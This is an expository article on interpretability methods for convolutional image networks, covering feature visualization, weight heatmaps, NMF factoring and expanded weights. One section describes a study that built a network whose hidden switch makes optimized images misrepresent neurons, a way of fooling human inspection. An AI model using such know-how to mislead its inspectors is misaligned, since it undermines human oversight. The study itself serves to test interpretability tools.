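# Visualizing connections between neurons across layers of a convolutional network

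## What a picture of one neuron shows and what its connections add

A convolutional neural network classifies images by passing them through a stack of layers, each of which detects patterns in the output of the layer below. Early layers respond to edges and curves, and later layers respond to wheels, windows and whole cars. A connection visualization shows which neurons in earlier layers excite or inhibit a chosen neuron in a later layer, and by how much. Researchers derive these visualizations from the network's weights, from a gradient computed at one image, or by dividing the later neuron's activation among the neurons that feed it. The older and more common way to describe a neuron is a feature visualization, a single image optimized to activate that neuron as strongly as possible. A connection visualization takes more work to make and read, so it is useful only if it adds information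 that the feature visualization lacks.

### Layers, gates and paths

The activations of a convolutional layer form a block with a width, a height and a number of channels. A channel is one detector applied at every position, and researchers in this field usually treat a whole channel as one neuron. To compute neuron $j$ at position $(x,y)$, the layer takes a weighted sum over a small window of the layer below:

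$$z_j(x,y)=b_j+\sum_{i}\sum_{u,v}W[u,v,i,j]\;a_i(x+u,\,y+v)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of input channel $i$, $b_j$ is a constant (the bias), and $W$ is the weight array. Its four indices are the horizontal position in the window, the vertical position, the input channel and the output channel. For a fixed $i$ and $j$, the weights form a small grid with one number for each position in the window. A positive number at the top of the grid means that neuron $i$ raises neuron $j$ when it fires above the centre, and a negative number means that it lowers neuron $j$. A layer with a 5×5 window, 32 input channels and 64 output channels has 2,048 such grids, or 51,200 weights in total.

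The sum then passes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero: $a_j=\max(0,z_j)$. The ReLU acts as a gate that passes positive sums unchanged and blocks negative ones. Between some layers, the network also pools, which shrinks each channel by keeping only the largest or the average activation in each small patch. Pooling loses some information about where a neuron fired but none about which neuron it was, because it never mixes channels.

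The gradient of a later neuron with respect to an earlier one is the rate at which the later activation changes when the earlier one changes slightly, with the input image fixed. The chain rule of calculus turns this rate into a sum over paths, where a path is a chain of neurons, one per layer, that leads from the earlier neuron to the later one:

$$\frac{\partial a_{\text{later}}}{\partial a_{\text{earlier}}}=\sum_{\text{paths}}\ \prod_{\text{steps}} g\,w$$

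Each step multiplies the path's contribution by the step's weight $w$ and by the state $g$ of the gate at its end, which is 1 if open and 0 if closed, so a single closed gate removes the path. Suppose neuron A feeds neuron B with weight 2 and neuron C with weight 1. B feeds neuron D with weight 3, and C feeds D with weight −4. With every gate open, the path through B contributes 6 and the path through C contributes −4, so the gradient of D with respect to A is 2 and A excites D. On an image that closes only B's gate, the gradient is −4 and A inhibits D.

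Researchers can also measure a neuron's effect by experiment, using ablation. They replace the neuron's activation with zero or with its average, run the rest of the network again, and record what changes. If A has an activation of 1 in the example and all biases are zero, D has an activation of 2. Setting B to zero lowers D's sum to −4, which closes D's gate, so D's activation falls from 2 to 0. This drop is smaller than the 6 that the path through B contributed to D's sum.

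### An image optimized for one neuron

Most of the work on connections concerns InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Szegedy and colleagues at Google presented in 2014. It sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Its main layers run from mixed3a to mixed5b, and 4c:447 means channel 447 of layer mixed4c. In many branches of these layers, a 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels before a 3×3 or 5×5 convolution, so even neighbouring named layers have an extra ReLU between them.

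Training a network means holding the images fixed and adjusting the weights. Feature visualization, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. In the notation of *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), with $f_t^l(x)$ for the activation of neuron $t$ in layer $l$ on image $x$, the goal and the repeated step towards it are

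$$x^*=\arg\max_x f_t^l(x),\qquad x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial f_t^l(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The usual starting point is random noise, and for a whole channel the usual quantity to maximize is its average over all positions. The search finds a local maximum, so different starting noise can lead to different images. Without some restraint it also tends to end in fine-grained patterns that activate the neuron strongly and look like static to a person. Practitioners therefore jitter and rotate the image between steps, penalize abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, or build the image out of waves rather than pixels.

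There are good reasons to describe a neuron by its optimized image alone. The procedure is automatic and produces one picture that a person can take in at a glance. A full list of the neuron's inputs, by contrast, contains hundreds of weight grids, each of which means little until the neurons at the other end have been described. The procedure also requires no assumptions about the rest of the network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which proposed studying InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, adds a causal argument that everything in the optimized image is there because adding it made the neuron fire more. This isn't guaranteed for photographs that activate the neuron. A neuron that responds to dogs' eyes will have whole dogs' faces among its top photographs, because eyes and faces occur together, while an optimized image could in principle contain eyes alone.

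Automation also makes the method easy to share. OpenAI's *Microscope* is a website that shows visualizations of every significant layer and neuron of eight vision models (nine, according to a later line of the announcement). Visualizing a network systematically can take hundreds of hours of GPU time, but because the results are already online, a researcher can look up a neuron in seconds. OpenAI credits this speed with helping its researchers discover features they had not expected, including neurons that detect a boundary between a finely patterned region and a smooth one.

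### The car detector

The announcement of Microscope also gives an example of what a researcher might conjecture, that 4c:447 detects cars by combining a window detector, 4b:237, with a wheel detector, 4b:373. The optimized image for 4c:447 shows a car, and the neuron's connections help explain how the network detects one. Olah and colleagues found that the neuron responds to windows at the top of its convolutional window and to wheels at the bottom. To see this, they multiplied the weights of the successive convolutions together as if there were no ReLU between them, a shortcut known as expanded weights.

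The same grids contain negative weights. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, describe the car detector as excited by windows above and wheels below, and inhibited by wheels above and windows below. They attribute the neuron's selectivity to subtracting this inhibition from the excitation, not to excitation alone. The connections therefore show which parts the neuron responds to, how those parts must be arranged, and what counts as evidence against a car.

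A viewer might guess the parts and their arrangement from the optimized image, since cars do have windows above their wheels, but the inhibition is harder to infer. A simplified neuron might have four inputs between 0 and 1, for windows above, windows below, wheels above and wheels below. One version adds windows above to wheels below and ignores the other two inputs. Another version also subtracts the other two. Both reach their maximum of 2 on an ordinary car, and the same image can serve as the optimized image for both, so the absence of wheels at the top of that image doesn't show whether they would suppress the neuron or have no effect. The two versions respond differently to a picture crammed with windows and wheels at every height, such as a multi-storey car park seen from the street. The version without inhibition still gives 2, and the version with inhibition gives 0.

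In neuroscience, a neuron's receptive field is what drives it, and its projective field is what it drives. Liu and colleagues trace this framework to Lehky and Sejnowski (1988). A feature visualization summarizes the receptive field. Connections to earlier layers break that summary into parts, and connections to later layers describe the projective field, which the visualization does not show.

Olah and colleagues report that the car detector's projective field includes no pure car detector in the next layer. The car signal goes to a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, which makes those neurons polysemantic (responsive to several unrelated things). This is surprising because one would expect a car detector to feed a better car detector, and a picture of the neuron alone would not suggest these connections. Projective fields can also confirm a reading of a neuron. Neurons in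 InceptionV1 that seem to detect curves feed later neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as one would expect of curve detectors. Olah and colleagues count this, along with feature visualization, among seven kinds of evidence that the curve detectors are what they appear to be.

### Optimized images and photographs can take different routes

Everything so far takes for granted that the optimized image describes the neuron's receptive field correctly, as far as it goes. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that this can fail completely. They altered InceptionV1 so that optimized images and natural images run through different paths. Take a neuron F in the last layer that responds to feathers and a neuron D that responds to donuts. The altered network has a new neuron A in place of F, and between them stands a small classifier E, trained to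 output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimized image at any stage of its making. Two intermediate neurons do the switching, with $k$ a large constant:

$$B=\text{ReLU}(D-kE),\qquad C=\text{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big),\qquad A=B+C$$

On a photograph, $E=1$ closes the gate of B, so A equals the feather neuron. During feature visualization, $E=0$ closes the gate of C, so A equals the donut neuron. The optimized image for A therefore shows a donut, although A does not respond to donuts in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues used the same mechanism to shuffle the visualizations of the entire last layer, or replace them with the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, due to errors by the classifier, which is right 99.49% of the time.

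Geirhos and colleagues' other construction needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that optimized images usually activate a neuron far more strongly than any photograph does. They added neurons to a layer of ResNet-50, a later and deeper network, with biases so negative that the added neurons stay at zero on natural images and switch on only at those extreme activations. All 512 neurons of the layer then had nearly the same feature visualization, and the network's classification accuracy did not change.

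These devices were built into networks deliberately, so they show what can happen but not whether it happens in ordinary networks. To find out, Geirhos and colleagues tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They used the neurons of the last layer, where each neuron is known to stand for one class, and checked whether the optimized image for a class activates the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of that class do. They measured similarity by rank correlation, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, which means that a visualization of "cat" had about as much in common with photographs of cats there as photographs of pizza do. The score rose only in the last third.

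Some of that gap is to be expected, because early layers respond to colour and fine texture, and an optimized image may well differ from a photograph in both, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. The low scores in the middle layers are harder to explain this way, because neurons there already respond to parts of objects. The test covers only last-layer neurons, whose images must be optimized through the whole network, and a neuron halfway up, such as 4c:447, might do better. The finding also matters for connections, because gradients depend on which gates are open. An optimized image that activates different neurons from a photograph also opens different gates, so the connections measured on it may not be the ones that operate on photographs.

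Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a perfect feature visualization, consisting of the images that maximize and minimize a function along with both values, lets someone predict the function's value on a new image. Guessing the midpoint between the two values is wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no method can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee to tell whether the new image's value is closer to the maximum or the minimum. For any network, another exists with the same extremes and very different behaviour in between. For example, the two simplified car detectors above share a maximum and a minimum, but on the crowded picture one is at its maximum and the other at its minimum. The result holds even under strong assumptions, such as that the function is convex or always rises with its inputs, and fails only for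 very simple functions.

These theorems concern what optimized images can guarantee in the worst case. A trained network isn't designed to mislead, so the images may still permit good guesses about it. But the theorems do show that the images lack information about how the neuron behaves away from its peak. The weights determine that behavior. Geirhos and colleagues recommend optimized images for exploring a network and advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis.

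### Whether the images help people predict

If optimized images let people make good guesses about a neuron, people who see them should be able to predict how it responds to new photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) reports the first in a series of experiments. Participants studied reference images for a neuron and then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. With optimized images as references, they were right 82 ± 4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary photographs that strongly activate the neuron, they were more accurate, faster and more confident.

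That task tests only whether a person can recognize the kind of thing a neuron responds to. Optimized images are also claimed to show which part of an image causes the response, such as the eye rather than the whole face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a neuron of InceptionV1 and covered a different part of each with a 90×90-pixel square, filled with the average colour of the area it covered. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the neuron more. The experiment involved 323 online participants and the two lead authors, more than 12,000 trials, and neurons drawn at random from nine layers.

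| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Optimized images | 67 ± 4% (68 ± 4% in the paper's abstract) |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture with optimized images | about 66% to 67% |

Optimized images raised people's accuracy by seven or eight percentage points, and photographs raised it by about the same amount. With no images, people already reached 60%, because they can guess that a square over the main object does more harm than a square over the sky. People therefore extracted little causal information from the optimized images, even in a comparison that the experimenters made as easy as they could, though the images may still contain that information.

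*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that no newer model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), and that the most modern designs were harder. The study used the two-photograph task on 767 neurons from nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, and collected more than 130,000 responses. For every model, people did better with photographs than with optimized images. They scored about 80% with photographs on the easiest version of the task, where the query images came from the extremes of each neuron's range, but did much worse on less extreme images. Since InceptionV1 was among the easiest models to interpret, experience with it probably makes feature visualization seem more informative than it generally is.

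Even these percentages probably overstate how well participants understood the neuron. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the two-photograph task but replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the exact middle of the neuron's range, which carry almost no information about it. Participants should have dropped to 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (an image network without the convolutional stack). This is probably because they could still see the weakly activating reference images and rule out the photograph that resembled them. Colin and colleagues did not run this control on InceptionV1, so it is uncertain how much of Borowski's 82% reflects understanding of the neuron. The occlusion experiment is less affected because it had its own no-image baseline.

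Colin and colleagues then showed people an optimized image, nine photographs and heatmaps together, and asked them either to click where the feature should fire in a new photograph or to describe the feature in words. Of the six vision transformers in the study, people described DINOv2's features with the most confidence, but DINOv2 ranked last both in the clicking task and in how well people's descriptions agreed. Feeling sure about what a feature means is therefore poor evidence that the interpretation is right.

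### Better images

Several groups have since tried to repair the images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that both standard practices distort. Optimization drifts away from anything a camera could produce. Picking the top photographs from a dataset imposes a sharp cutoff, and a small shift of the cutoff can swap many of the photographs and suggest another meaning. They propose to sample images from

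$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the distribution of natural images, $s(x)$ is the activation, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours it. Among all distributions with a given average activation, this one stays closest to natural images. Their numerical comparison of cutoffs uses a two-dimensional toy distribution, and their application is to DINOv3, another transformer, so the size of the benefit for a convolutional network is still open.

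*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations produced by real photographs instead of maximizing a neuron's activation. It takes photographs that strongly activate the target neuron, records how the activations of earlier channels are distributed on them, and optimizes an image until its own activations have a similar distribution. The method penalizes a repetitive pattern that fills the frame with eyes, because the pattern would put far too many high values in one channel. When ResNet-50 classified images optimized for its own classes, it recognized 99.9% of those from VITAL and 29% of those from MACO, a leading earlier method. CLIP, an image-and-text model that wasn't used to make the images, correctly named 67% of the VITAL images, 13% of the MACO images and 69% of real photographs. Participants in a 58-person study also rated VITAL's images closer to the photographs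 that activate an inner neuron.

That last comparison favours VITAL by design, because the method builds its images to match such photographs. Matching photographs also gives up some independence from a dataset and its accidental correlations, which was part of feature visualization's appeal. For example, photographs that activate a neuron for birds' beaks often contain grass, so channels that respond to grass are active too, and an image that matches all the activations will contain grass. To draw the beak neuron well, Görgün and colleagues first work out its connections. They weight every earlier channel by its relevance to the target neuron, which they compute by passing the target's activation backwards through the network layer by layer. Grass then drops out of the picture, because the channels for grass are active but don't contribute to the beak neuron's activation.

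## Connections read from the weights

A trained network's activations change with each new photograph, but its weights stay fixed. Together with the biases, the weights determine every activation the network can produce. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) conclude that researchers ultimately have to understand the weights. They compare a trained network to a compiled computer program, with the weights as its machine instructions, and also to a brain. Neuroscientists who map a brain's wiring learn which neurons connect to which, but not whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. Anyone with a copy of an artificial network can read both from its weights.

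On this view, a connection is the grid of weights between two neurons, which is the same for every image, so there is no need to choose a typical photograph. For adjacent layers this requires no approximation, because the weight $W[u,v,i,j]$ is exactly the amount by which the sum $z_j$ rises when neuron $i$'s activation at offset $(u,v)$ rises by one. The image affects only whether the gate after the sum is open.

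Researchers rarely look at weights beyond the first layer. Voss and colleagues give three reasons: a weight between two hidden neurons means little until we know what the neurons detect, the interesting interactions often span several layers, and there are too many weights to look through. Their article belongs to the Circuits thread, a series in the journal *Distill* that mostly studied InceptionV1. They believe the series was the first work to map weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms, but other researchers had already visualized connections between layers.

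### Early drawings of connections

A first-layer neuron's weights are easy to draw as a small colour picture because its inputs are the red, green and blue channels of the image. Second-layer weights connect to first-layer neurons, so drawing them requires some way to relate those neurons to the image.

Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, used addition. They trained a deep belief network, an older type of network that learns from unlabelled data, and compared its two layers with V1 and V2, two areas of the brain's visual cortex. They drew a second-layer neuron $k$ as a weighted sum of first-layer filters:

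$$v_k=\sum_j w_{jk}\,f_j$$

Here $f_j$ is the picture formed by the weights of first-layer neuron $j$, and $w_{jk}$ is the weight from $j$ to $k$. The first layer learned filters for short edges at particular places and angles. Lee and colleagues found second-layer neurons for contours, corners and junctions. A weighted sum depicts these neurons well, because edges that line up add to a longer line and edges that meet add to a corner. Hu, Qi and Zhang drew 200 second-layer neurons of the same type of network this way in *Hierarchical K-Means Algorithm*.

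Drawing a neuron as the weighted sum of the filters that feed it can fail when the neuron responds to any of several patterns. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the network's second layer that detect an edge at a given angle regardless of which side is dark. Such a neuron is excited by a filter for dark-to-light edges and by its negative, a filter for light-to-dark edges. If the two weights are equal, the drawing is $f+(-f)=0$, a blank square, although the neuron responds strongly to edges. The filters' outputs don't cancel in the network because each passes through a ReLU before the neuron adds them, and at most one of the two is positive at any position.

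*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) compared weighted sums of this kind with activation maximization, the procedure behind feature visualization. Activation maximization runs the real network, including its nonlinear steps, so it would produce an edge for the edge neuron. But unlike a weighted sum, which has a weight for each filter, the optimized image doesn't show which first-layer neurons contributed.

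DrawNet, also called DrawCNN, is an early tool from researchers at MIT that draws connections between neurons in successive layers as a graph. Bolei Zhou's slide deck *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks* presents it after a series of older computer-vision models that represented an object as a set of arranged parts. The comparison is natural because a wheel detector linked to a car detector resembles a part linked to an object. Another slide deck, *What’s going on inside deep networks?*, shows the tool for layers from conv1 to pool5. Neither deck defines the strength of a link. A link could stand for a weight, a product of weights or a tendency of two neurons to fire together, so DrawNet is not evidence for any one definition of a connection.

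### Displays for adjacent layers

The displays in *Visualizing Weights* keep the list of weights and use optimized images to label the neurons. The basic version shows the input neurons with the largest weights to one later neuron, with each weight grid drawn as a heatmap beside a feature visualization of the input neuron. Voss and colleagues liken the feature visualizations to the variable names a programmer assigns while reverse-engineering a program. *An Overview of Early Vision* uses the same comparison and adds that a label isn't meant to capture everything the neuron does. Geirhos and colleagues showed that an optimized image can misrepresent what activates a neuron on photographs. If that happens with an input neuron, the heatmap still shows the correct location and strength of the connection, but the reader will associate the connection with the wrong pattern.

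Designers call a set of heatmaps drawn at the same scale "small multiples". One row of them shows the main inputs to a neuron such as mixed3b:342 and the positions where each input excites or inhibits it. When two families of neurons interact, a table of heatmaps can show every pairing, as Voss and colleagues do for curve detectors. Aligning the heatmaps makes patterns across a family easier to see than in any single heatmap.

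*An Overview of Early Vision* selects the inputs to display by ranking them by the L2 norm of their grids, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The norm ignores sign, so a grid that excites at the top and inhibits equally at the bottom stays in the display because its norm is large, even though its average is zero. The article also lets readers open a neuron's 50 strongest connections to the layer before and 50 strongest to the layer after, as a check against cherry-picking.

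Ranking connections by the size of their weights can be misleading. With a ReLU, multiplying all of a neuron's incoming weights and its bias by 10 makes its activation ten times as large. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 then cancels the change, so the network computes exactly what it did before. But the neuron's outgoing grids are now a tenth as large and may drop out of a list of the strongest connections. A large weight from a neuron that fires weakly can matter less than a small weight from one that fires strongly, and the weights alone don't show how strongly a neuron usually fires.

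Another display divides the weights by position instead of by input neuron. At each position in the window, the weights to all input neurons form a vector, and feature visualization can optimize an image for that vector just as it can for a single neuron. For the car detector, the result is a grid of small images with windows above and wheels below. The grid is compact and includes every input neuron. Voss and colleagues note that it fails when a position responds to several very different things, because one image has to represent them all. Like other optimized images, it also shows inhibition poorly, while the heatmaps show it directly as negative numbers.

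### Factoring the weights

Families of similar neurons often draw on the same inputs in different arrangements. To find shared inputs, Voss and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a large array of numbers by combining a few components. Their one-sided version constrains only one of the two arrays that it produces. Writing $p$ for a position $(u,v)$ in the window, the approximation for the weights from input neuron $i$ to later neuron $j$ is

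$$W[p,i,j]\approx\sum_{f=1}^{F}S[p,f,j]\;C[f,i],\qquad C\ge 0$$

Each component $f$ is a mixture of input neurons, in the non-negative amounts given by $C[f,\cdot]$. The grid $S[\cdot,f,j]$ shows where that mixture excites neuron $j$ (positive values) and where it inhibits the neuron (negative values). A mixture of neurons is also a direction in the layer's activations, so feature visualization can produce an image of it.

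The high-low frequency detectors, which respond to a boundary between a finely patterned region and a smooth one, are the best example. Voss and colleagues factored the weights from the layer conv2d2 to six of these detectors into two components. One component is a mixture of conv2d2 neurons for fine patterns, and its five largest amounts range from 0.93 to 0.55. The other is a mixture for smooth regions, and its five largest range from 0.44 to 0.34. Each detector is excited by fine patterns and inhibited by smooth ones on one side, and the reverse is true on the other side. Since conv2d2 has 192 neurons, a complete set of heatmaps for the six detectors would contain 1,152 grids. The factored version has twelve grids and a description of each mixture, and it clearly shows that the six neurons do the same thing at different angles.

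Voss and colleagues also list drawbacks of factoring. A component can be as hard to interpret as a polysemantic neuron. The network applies its ReLUs to neurons, not components, so it is awkward to reason about what happens to a component after the ReLU. And if each neuron has its own components, a researcher has to convert them back to neurons to combine the separate analyses into a description of the network. Factoring therefore works best for a family of neurons that clearly share their inputs.

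None of these displays deals with the long tail of small weights. Any selection of the strongest inputs omits hundreds of weaker ones, and Voss and colleagues don't know how much of a neuron's behaviour depends on them. They hoped that networks with few nonzero weights would make the problem easier. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues later trained language models with most weights constrained to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. After pruning the models down to the parts needed for simple hand-made tasks, they often found neurons that match natural concepts, with a few easily interpreted connections between them. This supports the hope for networks trained this way, but InceptionV1 was not, so the problem of its small weights remains.

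Those weights are exact, but even a large one may have no useful function. When a network represents more features than it has neurons, features share neurons, which creates weights between unrelated features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider these interference weights a central obstacle to describing a whole model from its weights. They add that avoiding them was their main reason for studying graphs that explain a model's behaviour on one example at a time. This is a notable concession from Olah, a leading proponent of reading the weights who wrote the first draft of *Visualizing Weights*.

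### Stripes in the last layer

NMF can also reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single neuron. With three components, each can be shown as red, green or blue, so that every neuron's weights become one small colour image and a reader can scan a whole layer quickly. In most layers of InceptionV1 these images show varied shapes, but in the last convolutional layer nearly all of them consist of horizontal stripes. Ludwig Schubert, a member of the Circuits group, found the stripes by accident and thought they were a bug.

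In *Weight Banding* (2021), Petrov, Voss and colleagues investigated where the stripes come from. A horizontal stripe means that the neuron's weights vary from top to bottom but not from left to right. The stripes appear in the image classifiers InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG19 but not in the older AlexNet, which is the only one of the four without a pooling step between its last convolution and its final layers. In InceptionV1 this step is global average pooling, which replaces each channel with its average over the whole image and so discards where a pattern occurred. Petrov and colleagues suspected that the stripes preserve some information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise discard.

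They tested this on a simplified network with six groups of convolutions and global average pooling at the end. When they trained it on images rotated by 90 degrees, the stripes rotated too. This rules out a quirk of the software and suggests that the stripes come from the difference between up and down in photographs. When they removed the pooling, the stripes disappeared, but that version had 49 times as many weights in its final layer and overfitted. Both results held when they retrained InceptionV1 and ResNet-50. In VGG19, the stripes rotated with the images but remained when the pooling was removed.

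Another result fits the explanation less well. Petrov and colleagues averaged only along each row, so that information about vertical position still reached the final layer. The stripes disappeared from the last convolutional layer but appeared in the one before it. The explanation gives no obvious reason for stripes there, and the result surprised the researchers. So pooling affects the stripes, but the reason is still partly a guess. A researcher examining the layer one optimized image at a time would probably never have asked about the stripes, because no individual weight in the layer is unusual.

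### Expanded weights between distant layers

No stored weight joins two neurons that are two or more layers apart. Expanded weights fill the gap by treating the layers between them as if they were linear. Let neuron $i$ feed a middle layer of neurons $j$, which feeds neuron $k$. Remove the ReLU in the middle, so that $a_j=z_j$, and substitute the sum for the middle layer into the sum for $k$. Every activation $a_i$ then appears multiplied by a product of two weights. Collecting the products that refer to the same offset $p$ gives

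$$E[p,i,k]=\sum_{j}\ \sum_{q+r=p}W_1[q,i,j]\;W_2[r,j,k]$$

where $q$ is a position in the window of the middle layer and $r$ a position in the window of neuron $k$. Each term is one path from $i$ to $k$. The formula is the chain rule's sum over paths with every gate set to 1. For more layers, each path picks up one more weight per layer. Two windows of width $m$ and $n$ combine into one of width $m+n-1$, so two 3×3 convolutions give a 5×5 grid of expanded weights.

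In a one-dimensional example, neuron A feeds neuron B with weights [1, 2, 1], and B feeds neuron D with weights [1, 0, −1]. D therefore reads B one step to the left with weight 1 and one step to the right with weight −1. Relative to D, the left B reads A at offsets −2, −1 and 0, contributing 1, 2 and 1. The right B reads A at offsets 0, 1 and 2, contributing −1, −2 and −1. The two contributions cancel at offset 0. Suppose A also feeds a neuron C with weights [1, 1, 1], and C feeds D with weights [−1, 0, 1].

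| Offset of A from D | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through B | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Through C | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Expanded weights | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

According to the bottom row, A excites D from one step to the left, inhibits it from one step to the right, and has no effect from farther away. The zeros at the ends of the row are correct only while the gates of B and C are both open. When an image closes C's gates, the row for B describes the real network, and A also affects D from two steps away.

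Voss and colleagues compute expanded weights by taking a gradient through the network, which avoids multiplying out the paths by hand. They first remove each nonlinear step or replace it with the closest linear one. The gradient of the resulting linear function is the same for every input image and doesn't depend on the biases. One backward pass from neuron $k$ gives its expanded weights to every neuron of the chosen earlier layer. With this method, researchers also don't need to know how a particular piece of software stores its weights. For instance, after training, batch normalization multiplies each channel's output by a fixed number, which the gradient includes automatically.

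Expanded weights have an advantage over stored weights because they don't depend on the scale of the middle neurons. If someone multiplies a middle neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10, the network behaves the same, and the expanded weights don't change because the two factors cancel in the product. Expanded weights still depend on the scale of the neurons at the two ends.

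### Bottlenecks, pooling and shortcuts

The most common use of expanded weights in InceptionV1 is to skip the 1×1 convolutions that reduce the number of channels. A branch that reduces 192 channels to 16 and then applies a 5×5 convolution with 32 outputs needs 15,872 weights, compared with 153,600 for a direct 5×5 convolution on all 192 channels. The 16 neurons in the middle each carry a lot of information and are often polysemantic, so labels for them would be of little use. *An Overview of Early Vision* treats the two convolutions as a compressed form of one large array and draws their product, although a ReLU lies between them. Several of the "adjacent" connections in the Circuits articles, including many in mixed3a and mixed3b, are therefore expanded weights.

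Max pooling passes on the value from a different position for different images. Its natural linear substitute is average pooling, which spreads a weight $w$ after a 3×3 pool over nine positions as $w/9$ each. *An Overview of Early Vision* instead repeats the full weight $w$ at all nine positions when it draws the branches that begin with max pooling. The two drawings have the same shape but differ in scale by a factor of nine. If the pattern occurs at only one position, with activation 1, the true contribution is $w$, which the repeated weights match, while averaging gives $w/9$. If the pattern occurs at all nine positions, the true contribution is still $w$, which averaging now matches, while the repeated weights give $9w$. The choice of scale therefore affects any comparison between inputs that arrive through pooling and inputs that don't.

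ResNets add a complication of their own, the residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output. In the linear version, a block with expanded weights $F$ becomes $I+F$, where $I$ connects every channel to itself with weight 1 at the same position. Two blocks in a row give

$$(I+F_2)(I+F_1)=I+F_1+F_2+F_2F_1$$

Across two residual blocks, the paths include one that skips both blocks, two that pass through one block, and one that passes through both. A neuron's strongest input may be the same-numbered channel a few layers back, connected by a shortcut whose weight of 1 is fixed by the design rather than learned. Multiplying weights as if the ReLUs weren't there also overstates the longer paths. When a ReLU's inputs are symmetric around zero, the straight line that best fits it has a slope of ½, not 1. Ignoring this changes only the overall scale if all paths cross the same number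 of ReLUs, but in a residual network, paths through a block cross more of them than the shortcut does.

### A detector for missing colour

Neuron mixed3b:208, which detects a black-and-white centre, is the clearest example in *Visualizing Weights* of what expansion can add. Its five strongest inputs in mixed3a, the layer below, are neurons that distinguish black and white from colour, but this doesn't explain how those neurons detect the absence of colour. *An Overview of Early Vision* explains this for a black-and-white detector in mixed3a. Almost all of its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so it responds roughly when none of those colours is present.

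Expanded weights combine the two steps. If a neuron has a positive weight from a black-and-white detector, and that detector has a negative weight from a colour detector, the product is negative, and many such products add up in the same place. The eighteen strongest expanded weights from conv2d2 to mixed3b:208 show that the neuron's inputs together detect an absence of colour in the centre. An optimized image with a grey centre couldn't establish this on its own.

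The signs of the expanded weights are more reliable than their sizes. Take a simplified black-and-white detector with activation $\max(0,\,1-c_1-c_2)$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are two colour signals. One colour signal of 1 reduces the activation to zero, so a second has no further effect. With both signals at 1, the linear version gives −1, a value the real neuron can't take. For mixed3b:208, all the main paths have the same sign, so the error changes the estimated size of colour's effect but not the conclusion. When paths have opposite signs, as for a boundary detector whose expanded weights cancel, the error can hide the connection entirely.

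Longer expansions are harder to read. Voss and colleagues found that weights expanded across many layers, such as those from conv2d1 to mixed3b:268, form smooth lobes that resemble drawings of electron orbitals. These shapes are typical of such expansions, but the researchers don't know how to interpret them. Some of the smoothness probably comes from the arithmetic. More paths contribute to positions near the centre than to positions at the edge, and convolving smooth grids produces still smoother ones. Convolving [1, 1, 1] with itself, for example, gives [1, 2, 3, 2, 1]. That would explain why the weights fade towards the edges, but not why there are separate lobes of excitation and inhibition.

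Geirhos and colleagues altered a network so that the optimized image for a feather neuron shows a donut. The network's wiring is known, which makes it a useful test of reading connections from the weights. The neuron, A, is the sum of $B=\text{ReLU}(D-kE)$ and $C=\text{ReLU}(F-k(1-E))$, where D responds to donuts, F responds to feathers and E is a classifier that recognizes photographs. A researcher who follows the stored weights one layer at a time would find the switch that the optimized image conceals, because B has a large negative weight from E and C has an equally large positive one.

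Expanded weights would not. Without the ReLUs, the sum is

$$A=(D-kE)+(F-k+kE)=D+F-k$$

and the classifier has disappeared. A seems to respond equally to donuts and feathers, with a weight of 1 from each. In the real network, whenever F is active on a photograph, the rate is 1 for feathers and 0 for donuts. During feature visualization, with D active, the two rates change places.

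## Connections read from the gradient at a fixed input

The rates at which feathers and donuts affect neuron A are not among the stored weights, because they depend on which gates the image opens. Each rate is a gradient at a fixed input, and a connection can be defined as this gradient for a given image.

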